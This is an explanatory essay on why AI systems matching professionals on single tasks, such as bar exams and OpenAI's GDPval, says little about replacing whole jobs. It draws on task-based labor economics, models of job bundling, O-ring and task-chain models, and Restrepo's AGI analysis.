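# Why beating professionals on isolated tasks says little about replacing their judgment

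## Tasks, jobs and professional judgment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or outscore doctors, lawyers and financial analysts on many tests of single tasks from their work, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract clause. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often take such results as evidence that AI can do entire jobs, and therefore as an early sign that workers will lose them. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the tested task relates to the rest of the professional's work. Labor economists developed a vocabulary for this relation while studying an earlier generation of computers.

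### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a unit of work that turns given inputs into an output. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) distinguishes a task from a skill, which is a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities assigned to one person. An occupation, such as "family doctor", groups jobs of the same kind, though the mix of tasks can differ a good deal between workplaces.

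When a patient complains of tiredness, a family doctor asks questions, examines the patient, decides which blood tests are worth ordering, makes a diagnosis, chooses a treatment the patient will put up with, explains it, writes up the record, and decides whether to send the patient to a specialist or wait two weeks. A test that gives a model a written case and asks for the diagnosis covers only one of these tasks, and whoever wrote the case has already asked the questions and decided which findings to include.

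O\*NET, an online service developed for the US Department of Labor, is the standard catalog of what workers in each US occupation do. Its 2010 version covered 903 occupations. Labor market analysts supplied the original data, and surveys of workers and experts keep it up to date. Each entry lists specific tasks and gives standardized ratings. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb marks a low level and performing open-heart surgery marks a high one.

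Researchers use such catalogs to measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts a much-cited result that 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks are exposed to language models, with the heaviest exposure in well-paid occupations that require a degree. The 10% threshold is low enough that a doctor whose only exposed work was writing up records could count among the 80%.

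Scoring an occupation from its tasks also requires a rule for combining the task scores, usually an average. Critics cited in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) object that an average treats each task as a separate contribution to output, when some tasks form chains and others are bottlenecks. The method in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of rule can change a score. It gives each task the lowest score among its component activities, so a task with four trivial pieces of text work and one legally fatal step scores 0. It then takes a weighted average across the occupation's tasks, so a job with ten equally important tasks, nine fully automatable and one not at all, scores 0.9. If it used the lowest score here too, the job would score 0. Which rule fits a given job is a question for economic models of task bundling, the grouping of tasks into one job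 because splitting them up is costly.

### Judgment and prediction

Professional judgment here means deciding what the problem is, what evidence to seek, when to depart from the rule and when to stop or refer the matter to someone else, and answering for the result. Economists who write about AI often use the word more narrowly. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) acknowledge the broad meaning but use the word only for working out payoffs. In their model, a person chooses an action whose payoff depends on an uncertain state of the world. Prediction gives the probability of each state, and judgment determines how good or bad each action would be in each state.

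Their example from radiology shows the difference. A machine calculates that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. These percentages alone don't determine whether the doctor should order a biopsy. Suppose, to simplify, that only mistakes cause harm, where *M* is the harm from leaving a cancer alone and *B* is the harm from an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of cancer is *p*, the biopsy is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. At one chance in three, a missed cancer has to be more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. It surely is for a healthy patient of forty, but it may not be for a very frail patient of ninety, even if the scan and the prediction are identical in both cases.

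In a later model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divide judgment in two. "Opportunity judgment" is the ability to recognize that there is something to start or improve. "Payoff judgment" is the ability to know which action to take in a given state, and here their example is a physician who has made a diagnosis and must find a treatment. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p*, and the physician can turn a diagnosis into a treatment with probability α, the expected payoff before the cost of effort is

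α × [*p* × (gain if right) + (1 − *p*) × (loss if wrong)],

where the loss is a negative number. An AI tool that improves diagnosis raises *p*, but α multiplies whatever that improvement is worth. At α = 0 a perfect diagnosis is worth nothing. A diagnostic test measures *p*.

These two kinds of judgment cover much of the broader definition, because opportunity judgment comes close to deciding what the problem is. Neither includes liability for the result, which is the legal duty to bear the cost of a mistake.

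The theory also doesn't show that machines lack judgment. The 2018 model assumes that only people can work out payoffs, because AI had no way to infer what people value beyond some rudimentary experiments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) rejects this assumption. It argues that AI agents that plan, act and learn increasingly take on the judgment such models reserve for humans, and that what stays scarce is the human capacity to verify the work and take responsibility for it. This argument is also theoretical, so only observation can settle the question. A test that supplies the goal and the evidence in advance is poorly suited to settling it, because it gives an AI model little chance to show good judgment or to fail through bad judgment.

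### How the analysis moved from jobs to tasks

Economists had observed for years that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that calling this "skill-biased" change merely labeled the correlation, and asked what computers do. They took a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task "routine" if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code, as with driving through city traffic or forming a persuasive argument.

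Their model puts both kinds into one equation for output:

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β,

where *R* is routine labor, *C* is computer capital, *N* is nonroutine labor and β is a number between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket, computers and people are interchangeable. Outside it they are not: without nonroutine labor output falls to zero, and every unit of that labor produces more as *C* grows. Cheaper computers therefore push people out of some tasks and make them more valuable in others.

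Autor and colleagues found that their model fit official descriptions of occupations and census and survey records from 1960 to 1998. The labor going into routine tasks declined from the 1970s onward, while nonroutine analytic and interactive work rose, especially in industries that were computerizing fast. When they translated these changes into demand for education, the model accounted for 60% of the estimated shift toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the work done within nominally identical occupations, which a count of job titles would miss.

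The line between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer separates what machines can do from what they can't. Language models do many tasks that nobody could have written down as rules in 2003, including legal drafting and medical diagnosis. But the method of asking which tasks a machine can take over, and then what happens to the rest, is still useful.

### 47% or 9%

The first major dispute over predicting the fate of jobs from their tasks began with Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they reviewed the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one as automatable only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and applied it to 702 occupations.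 Occupations with a predicted probability of automation above 0.7 counted as high risk, and these made up 47% of US employment.

The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but not that the experts were right about the technology.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that Frey and Osborne's method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. They used an international survey in which workers report what they do on the job. For the US respondents, they estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those reported tasks and with other characteristics such as education, then used the result to predict a probability of automation for each person's job. With the same 70% cut-off,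 only 9% of US workers fell into the high-risk group. Across 21 OECD countries, the share averaged 9% and ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

The gap arises because jobs rated as highly automatable can still involve working with other people, as two occupations show. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks work without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92%, and only 4% work without either.

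The lower figure is often quoted as a correction of the higher one, and it does correct the unit of analysis. But Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the 9% is not an independent estimate of what machines can do. Some of the drop is also probably statistical, because a regression's predictions tend to fall closer to the middle than the values used to fit it, and a job that moves from 75% to 65% leaves the high-risk group without becoming much safer. Both estimates also rest on a 2013 view that tasks involving social interaction resist automation, which is harder to defend now that machines converse fluently. Neither percentage is a usable forecast for present AI. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, the lesson researchers kept is that labels for whole occupations are too coarse.

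### The inference from test to job

The same leap from part to whole recurs when people read AI test scores as news about professions. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The model does at least as well as professionals on a test.
2. The test represents the task as professionals meet it at work.
3. Tasks of this kind make up the job.
4. The job requires nothing else.
5. Therefore the model can replace the professional.

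A high score directly supports only the opening premise, and even that support depends on the human baseline, meaning the score of the people used for comparison and the conditions they worked under. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Fast Company Middle East reported in *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* that an MIT researcher later argued the comparison group may have been people who had already failed the exam at least once.

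The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection within weeks of GPT-4's release, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," they wrote. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen some test material in training: it solved ten of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. They also doubted the exams' construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Professional exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and underemphasize practical skills that are hard to test in a standardized way.

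Part of this objection is now weaker. Developers have since built tests from realistic work products, and by early 2026 models had matched industry experts on one of them, OpenAI's GDPval. Such tests more plausibly represent the task, but they give much less support to the two premises about the job. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at the research group Epoch AI tried current models on three tasks from the writer's own work and forecast when models would succeed. The writer expected that even success on all three would not mean replacement by that date, because the tasks did not cover the whole job and the remaining work would become the new bottleneck.

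Some of what remains is tasks that a later test could include, and the rest lies between tasks. Barres and colleagues call the difficulty of a task technical when the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are given, and organizational when someone has to find them, reconcile them or obtain them from other people. In their example, a personnel officer must determine employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the right answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, some of which may conflict.

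However, a machine need not copy everything a worker does to take over the work. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines supplanted many functions of bank tellers without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. Frey and Osborne gave the example of prefabrication, which moves building work into factories, where robots no longer have to cope with weather and uneven ground. So even if a job now requires more than the tasks a machine can do, an employer can redesign it so that it no longer does.

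### Three meanings of "replace"

The inference's conclusion is also ambiguous. "Replace" can mean that the machine can do all the work of the job, that employers need fewer people in the occupation, or that those in charge, whether a hospital, a regulator or a client, let the machine act without a professional's approval.

How much of a job AI can do does not determine how many people will be employed to do it. A clinic where AI halves the time spent on records might manage with fewer doctors, even though the AI can do only a small part of a doctor's job, or it might equally see more patients. Frey and Osborne said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why a job "at risk" may survive: firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labor elsewhere. *The Human-AI Substitution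 Principle* (2026) therefore treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, so evidence about one does not establish the next.

Whether a machine is allowed to act alone is a separate question from how capable it is. A machine might be capable of everything a family doctor does and still need a licensed person's signature on the prescription. Conversely, a bank may let software refuse a suspicious card payment without human review, because the bank has decided in advance how much a wrongly refused customer matters compared with a fraud. Such permission does not prove that the machine decides as well as a person would. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents a model in which people hand some decisions over to machines even when human input would have made the decisions better.

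## Economic models of why a job is more than its tasks

An employer that wants a machine to take over one task has to separate that task from the rest of the job. Someone must decide which cases go to the machine, give it the facts it needs, and fit its output back into the work that people still do. In several recent economic models, the cost of this separation matters as much as how well the machine does the task.

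### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, begin with the point that labor markets price jobs rather than tasks. Their model describes a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can keep the job whole and give the worker AI as an aid, or have AI do that task without a worker and employ a person only for the other.

Suppose an accountant costs $100 an hour and spends ten hours on each client, six preparing the figures and four giving advice. If the accountant uses AI to help with preparation, that part takes two hours, and each client costs $600 in labor. If the AI prepares the figures alone, the accountant spends only the four hours on advice, which costs $400, but someone has to collect the client's facts for the AI and explain its figures to the accountant. Leaving aside the price of the AI, the employer gains from splitting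 the job only if this extra work costs less than $200.

A job is a weak bundle if its tasks are easy to split up. The AI then takes over the task of preparing figures, and the accountant's job narrows to what is left. If the tasks are hard to split up, the job is a strong bundle, and the AI improves the accountant's work without replacing the accountant. The AI may be equally good at preparing figures in both cases, so it would get the same score in a test that compares it with professionals on that task alone.

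A narrower job doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. In the model, a weak bundle leads to the usual substitution of machines for labor only if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning a lower price attracts few extra purchases. Imas gives the example, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers still want only about ten a day, the firm dismisses nine people. If the lower price raised orders to 200 a day, the firm would need twenty workers.

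A strong bundle protects a role more reliably than it protects the number of people employed in it, which also depends on demand. In the accounting example, AI cuts the accountant's time per client from ten hours to six, even though the job stays whole. The firm then needs fewer accountants unless the number of clients rises by two-thirds or the accountants use the spare hours to do better work.

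### Why tasks stick together

Garicano explains the theory for general readers in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* and names three traits that make a bundle stronger. One is unpredictable demand. An employer that knew in advance which tasks a customer would need could send each to the right worker or machine, but a routine call about a software bug may turn out to involve a much harder problem with the customer's account. Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialized AI model for two years. The firm still depended on people to recognize what customers leave unsaid and to avoid exchanges that could end up on social media. A senior manager there said that separating this work from the routine part would require constant switching between AI and people, which would take too much coordination.

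Doing one task can also make a person better at the next. For instance, talking to the patient and going through the medical history helps a radiologist interpret a scan.

The remaining trait is joint output. When several contributors produce something together, it is hard to tell afterwards who contributed what. If an AI drafts a document and a professional signs it, clients and regulators want someone to answer for the whole document if it turns out to be wrong. The theory assumes this demand exists, and how far the law enforces it is a separate question.

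Splitting a job also loses context. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in an early version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show with a small calculation how this loss can hold a job together. They assume that a worker's wage rises with all the skills the job requires, and that the employer pays this wage for every hour, including hours spent on the easy parts. The labor cost of a job is then

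(sum of the skills its tasks require) × (working time + time spent handing the work over).

In their example, production takes three tasks, say design, drafting and delivery. Design requires 3 units of skill and 1 hour, drafting 1 unit and 2 hours, and delivery 2 units and 2 hours. If handing work over costs nothing, three specialists cost 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, while one person doing everything costs 6 × 5 = 30. If explaining a finished design to the drafter takes 3 hours and handing over the draft takes half an hour, three specialists cost 18.5. Giving design and drafting to the same person lowers the total to 18, so the employer combines them, even though it pays a designer's wage for drafting. The same reasoning explains why professors wipe their own boards. A cleaner's time is cheaper, but finding one in the middle of a lecture would waste more of the professor's time than it saves.

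The calculation assumes that the skills for different tasks don't overlap, which overstates the cost of a generalist. Demirer and colleagues point out that the trade-off needs only a much weaker assumption, that each task requires some skill the others don't.

Garicano's essay adds a reason that has little to do with efficiency. No contract or procedure covers everything, so someone must have the authority to settle what nobody foresaw, as when an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day. That person must have information that others share only with people they trust, bear the consequences of a bad decision, and have enough standing that the losing side accepts the result. These requirements resemble two parts of professional judgment, deciding when to depart from the rule and answering for the result. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire such standing if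 societies built the legal institutions for it, so this barrier could disappear without any change in what AI can do.

All these reasons are plausible, but nobody has a good measure of how strongly they hold a given job's tasks together. Garicano said that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, according to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk. The essay calls accounting a strong bundle and bookkeeping a weak one, partly on the basis of official projections that accounting will grow and bookkeeping will shrink. Classifying jobs this way is risky, because the theory can't be proved wrong if a job counts as a strong bundle just because it survived. To make a prediction, someone would have to measure the cost of splitting the job before AI is introduced.

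The closest thing to a general measurement is an estimate of how mixed jobs are. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) grouped about 19,000 tasks from the O\*NET catalog into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among them. In only 2% of occupations did a single category take up more than half the time, so most jobs combine several kinds of work. But this figure doesn't measure how hard it is to separate them, and Freund and Mann assume that a worker must perform every task in the occupation.

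### One bad task can spoil the rest

Averaging the scores of a job's tasks treats a weak one as a small deduction. In the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, a weak task can ruin everything. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Each *q* can stand for the chance that its task goes well enough for the whole job to succeed. In a job with ten tasks, a professional might do each at a quality of 0.95, while an AI does nine at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.50.

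| Who does the work | Calculation | Total quality |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 0.95¹⁰ | 0.60 |
| AI alone | 0.99⁹ × 0.50 | 0.46 |
| AI on nine tasks, professional on the tenth | 0.99⁹ × 0.95 | 0.87 |

The AI wins nine comparisons out of ten but does the whole job worse than the professional. Averaging the scores would mostly hide the problem, because the AI averages 0.94 and the professional 0.95. Sharing the work gives the best result, and it remains better than the professional working alone unless the handover loses more than about 31% of the quality.

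The same arithmetic can also favor replacing the professional. If the AI improved on the tenth task from 0.50 to only 0.66, it would match the lone professional on the whole job despite being far worse at that task. An employer that cares about cost might accept the AI alone, even though sharing the tasks between them would give better results.

This result depends on multiplication, which is a strong assumption. It means that a failure in any task ruins the output and that nobody repairs the damage. Many workplaces are organized to catch mistakes before they do harm. If a colleague caught half of the AI's failures on the tenth task, its quality there would rise to 0.75 and the total to 0.69, above the lone professional's 0.60. The same colleague checking the professional's tenth task would raise the professional's total only to 0.61. Some tasks also add to the value of the output without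 being essential to it. For example, a correct diagnosis is still useful if the letter to the patient is slightly clumsy.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker with limited time. In the version that Imas walks through, the worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it. If the employer automates *k* of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend all *h* hours on the remaining *n* − *k*. Let *m* be the quality the worker used to achieve on each task. Leaving aside the price of the machines, output rises if

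θ > *m* × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

If one task out of ten is automated, the right-hand side is 0.39 × *m*. A machine that does the task less than half as well as the worker can improve the result, because the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine tasks and these gains multiply. If nine tasks are automated, the machine has to do each of them about 77% as well as the worker did.

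Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. It can raise a worker's income after partial automation, because better work on the automated tasks makes the remaining bottleneck more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a similar argument that Autor made in 2015 about earlier automation. Indices that add up the exposure of separate tasks will therefore overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another.

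How much focus helps depends on whether more time keeps producing better work. The formula assumes that doubling the time always doubles the quality, with no ceiling. But in the ten-task example, the professional is already at 0.95 on the tenth task, so even perfect concentration could only raise the shared total from 0.87 to 0.91. A surgeon doesn't operate twice as well with twice the time, though the assumption is more reasonable, up to a point, for a lawyer working out a strategy.

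### What one task teaches about the next

The ten-task example assumes that the professional does the tenth task equally well whether or not they did the other nine. Trammell (2026) drops this assumption in *Workflows and Automation*. In Trammell's model, doing a task makes a worker more productive at related tasks, which may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of buying one task at a time.

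Trammell illustrates the idea with programming, in remarks quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. An AI that writes the code saves the first four hours, but people debug unfamiliar code more slowly. If the programmer is half as productive at debugging code they didn't write, debugging takes eight hours and the AI saves no time overall. If the AI then learns to debug as well, this second improvement saves all eight hours, although debugging was the same share of the original job as writing code.

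Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong learning spillovers a "workflow". Automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more, because nobody needs the practice anymore. The gains from automating at a larger scale are even greater if machines also learn from experience and can do a wider range of tasks than any one person.

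The result depends on the size of the spillover. If unfamiliar code takes only a quarter longer to debug, having AI write the code saves three hours out of eight, and the curve is nearly straight. Trammell considers a recent paper by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin evidence for the effect in programming, but spillovers probably vary a lot between professions. Taking a patient's history surely teaches a doctor things that help with the diagnosis, but it is less clear that typing up the record afterwards does.

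In the model, a person learns by doing the task, but a good summary of the AI's work at the handoff might replace some of that learning. An employer could then automate the early tasks without slowing the later ones as much.

### Chains of tasks

Demirer and colleagues conclude that an employer may give AI a task that a person does better, which at first seems to contradict the protective effect of bundling. Their model treats production as a fixed sequence of tasks, or "steps", that must all succeed. A person can do a task by hand, or instruct the AI and check its output, repeating this until the output is right. The employer can also use a "chain", in which the AI does several consecutive tasks and a person checks only the end result.

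If the person needs time *t* to instruct the AI and check the final output, and the AI succeeds at the tasks in the chain with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected cost in human time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …).

A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt requires only one check. Their numerical example illustrates this tradeoff. It is labeled here as a lawyer preparing a memo, with times in minutes.

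| Task | Time by hand | Time to instruct AI and check one attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cases | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Choosing which ones matter | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Writing them up | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each task is assigned separately, the lawyer should find the cases (25 minutes against an expected 26.3 with AI) and choose among them (6 against 11.7), while the AI should write them up (4.4 against 8). This division takes 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three tasks and the lawyer checks only the memo, an attempt succeeds about 26% of the time, so the lawyer needs about four attempts at 4 minutes each, or 15.6 minutes. The employer therefore has the AI choose the cases, even though it fails at that task seven times out of ten, because stopping for the lawyer to choose would break the chain of AI tasks.

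This example depends mostly on the lawyer's ability to recognize a bad memo. In the model, a check takes the same 4 minutes however many tasks came before it, and it always catches a failure. If the lawyer instead missed one bad memo in ten, about 22% of the accepted memos would be wrong, because most attempts are bad and the lawyer keeps trying until one looks right. A person who didn't choose the cases may also be worse at noticing that an important one is missing, which is Trammell's point applied to checking. Demirer and colleagues consider a version in which longer chains take longer to check, and chaining keeps its advantage as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added task separately. That version accounts for longer checks but not for mistakes in checking.

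The order of tasks also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two tasks that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable tasks are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check, and the time falls to about 24, even though the job's exposure score would be the same in either order.

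Unlike most of the theory in this area, the chain model has had some empirical testing. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude models for. They took the order of tasks from business processes documented by practitioners and, for a wider set of occupations, from sequences generated by a language model. Tasks done with AI came in consecutive runs far more often than they would by chance. People were more likely to use AI for a given kind of task where they also used it for the neighboring tasks. Among workflows with the same share of exposed tasks, people used AI for fewer of those tasks when the tasks were scattered through the workflow.

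These patterns fit the model, but other explanations could produce some of them. Neighboring tasks often use the same software and files, so a worker who opens an AI tool for one may keep using it for the next. The data also don't measure the quality of the finished work, which the assumption about checking concerns.

### When employers redraw the job

The models so far mostly describe what happens to a job when AI takes over part of it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) models employers who can also change which tasks make up a job. Tasks differ in the expertise they require, and the wage for a job depends on its most expert task. Putting easy tasks into an expert's job wastes expensive time, but moving those tasks to someone else forces that person to reconstruct what the expert already knows. Employers draw the boundaries between jobs where these costs balance.

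The effect of a machine depends partly on how it connects to the surrounding work. If it has standardized interfaces, so that anyone can supply its inputs and use its outputs, automating a task in the middle of a job tends to split the job in two. If running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the case, the job can expand to include more tasks instead. Under this theory, a hospital may find it easier to separate reading scans from patient care if its scan-reading software produces standard reports than if the software needs a doctor to supply the clinical history.

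Gans also finds that protecting a senior job can eliminate a junior one. For example, at a law firm where associates review documents and a partner advises clients, clients may insist that the partner answer for the whole case, which keeps the partner's job bundled. Once AI can review documents, the partner, who knows the case, can run the review personally, and the firm no longer needs the associates. This is an important qualification to Garicano and colleagues' description of bundling as a force that protects jobs, because the model with two tasks in a single job has no junior colleague.

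Automating document review may also threaten the supply of future partners, because lawyers learn their trade by doing it. *Automation, Learning and Career Dynamics* (2026) models an economy in which workers gain skill through the tasks they perform and later become managers. Cheaper automation can raise welfare or tip the economy into a trap in which too few people acquire skill. The result depends on whether the economy starts with a high or low rate of learning, so the model identifies a risk rather than forecasting an outcome.

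Gans's essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* uses the example of a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other doctors, while a separate technical role handles quality assurance. When AI starts to read the images, the hospital can either give the radiologist both consultation and oversight of the AI, or divide these tasks between a senior clinician and a specialist in monitoring models. The first choice rewards people who are reasonably good at both tasks, and the second rewards people who are excellent at one. A study based on the old job description could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI.

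The models don't settle whether AI itself will lead employers to split jobs or broaden them. According to the summary of his talk, Garicano sees unbundling as the real threat to workers. If coordination costs fall, AI takes over more tasks, and more people can do what remains of each job for less pay. An AI system that keeps a full record of a case and briefs whoever takes it over would make handovers easier in this way. But in Gans's model, AI that only reduces the loss of context can also lead employers to recombine tasks without automating any of them. Demirer and colleagues find that easier handovers favor narrower jobs, while automating a job's difficult tasks makes it cheaper to give one person a broad range of the rest.

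### When the bottleneck goes too

In several of these models, a large change can follow a long period in which AI has little effect. In Trammell's model, automating the first tasks in a workflow adds almost nothing, while automating the last ones adds a great deal. The chain model produces jumps because chaining tasks together becomes worthwhile only once AI is good enough. In an example with one easy and one difficult task, the employer uses no AI until a measure of its quality reaches 0.5, then uses it only for the easy task until about 0.92. Above that level, it becomes worthwhile to chain the two tasks, and each further improvement is worth more than before.

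Employers also have less reason to automate a task when the rest of the job still needs a person. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. In the first, the worker has 19 other tasks that still need a person. In the second, this is the last task left, so automating it saves the whole wage. Only the second firm has a strong reason to invest. Imas concludes that jobs built around a few core tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, are at greater risk than consulting, even though consultants score higher on exposure. A reader replied in the comments that professionals in complex jobs should then become more valuable at first but lose their jobs abruptly, because once outside developers have automated 19 of 20 tasks, the twentieth becomes worth automating everywhere at once.

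The models give reason not to extend today's trend in a straight line, but they don't show that a jump is coming. We would also see small effects if the last tasks proved very hard to automate.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens if AI eventually masters every task. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computers, and that computing power grows without limit. The paper divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or making decisions, has to expand or become infinitely valuable if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work doesn't have to; the suggested examples include hospitality and judging court cases.

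Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the supply of that work would stay fixed while computers' work kept expanding, and the imbalance would become so costly that it would be worth using computers for the human part too. People's ability to specialize in what they do relatively well doesn't prevent this. People may continue to work alongside computers, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

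What changes is how the market values their work. The amount of a given kind of work done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is the computing power devoted to that work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labor. Because people and computers now add to each other instead of multiplying, no employer would pay a person more than the computing would cost. If replicating an hour of a lawyer's most demanding work takes $30 of computing, $30 an hour is the most the lawyer can earn from it. The extra value of a human bottleneck, on which the focus mechanism depends, has gone. When technical progress rather than computing power is the limit, automating the last task that a skill can perform makes the wage for that skill drop at once, because the workers have no other task to move to.

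This puts a time limit on the O-ring argument, because the tenth task in the example protects the professional only while the AI does it badly. However, Restrepo assumes what test scores would have to establish, that AI can do all the work, including the parts researchers have not tested. The result is conditional on that assumption, concerns the distant future and gives no date.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, dispute other assumptions. In some work, such as sport, customers are partly paying for the human contribution, so computing cannot replace it. The economy in the main model needs only labor and computing power, but scarce minerals or energy could hold back growth even after AGI. Growth in computing may also slow, which would keep people cheaper than AI for many tasks long after AI could do them.

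They also question Restrepo's finding that workers as a group would earn more than in an economy without AGI. The proof rests on the idea that a group of workers could move to a zone without the technology and produce what they always did, so the economy must be paying them at least that much. But the comparison is with a world that has no automation, so it doesn't establish that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. Thompson and colleagues point out that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert tasks in a job.

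## Tests of AI against professionals on single tasks

The economic models take AI's performance on each task in a job as an input. Researchers mostly measure that performance with single-task comparisons, in which a model and professionals do the same specified task and someone compares their outputs. The best recent comparisons are much closer to real work than a bar exam is, and AI does well on them. How much a good result implies about a whole job depends on the test's design, which varies between professions.

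### General office work

The broadest comparison is *GDPval*, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for occupations with high total pay in which at least 60% of tasks are digital, using a language model to classify the tasks listed in O\*NET. Workers in the 44 selected occupations, which include lawyers, accountants, financial analysts, pharmacists and nurses but not physicians, together earn $3 trillion a year.

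Professionals from these occupations wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work that answers it, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times. On average, a task takes a professional about seven hours.

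The researchers scored the models on 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Experts in the same occupation received the request and the files, then ranked the unlabeled pieces of competing work. A single comparison took more than an hour. Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the test launched. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human expert's. Claude was strongest on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, matched the experts.

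"Parity" can be misleading because ties count in the model's favor. A model that won 40 comparisons out of 100, tied 15 and lost 45 would score 55%, even though graders preferred the expert's work more often than the model's. However, the expert who did the task usually had a distinguished career and had also written the task, so a model that keeps up with these experts would probably beat many ordinary members of the same occupation.

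The graders' preferences are also a rough measure of quality. Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. Some graders may have guessed which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Nobody used the documents afterward, so graders could judge only how good they looked to a fellow professional.

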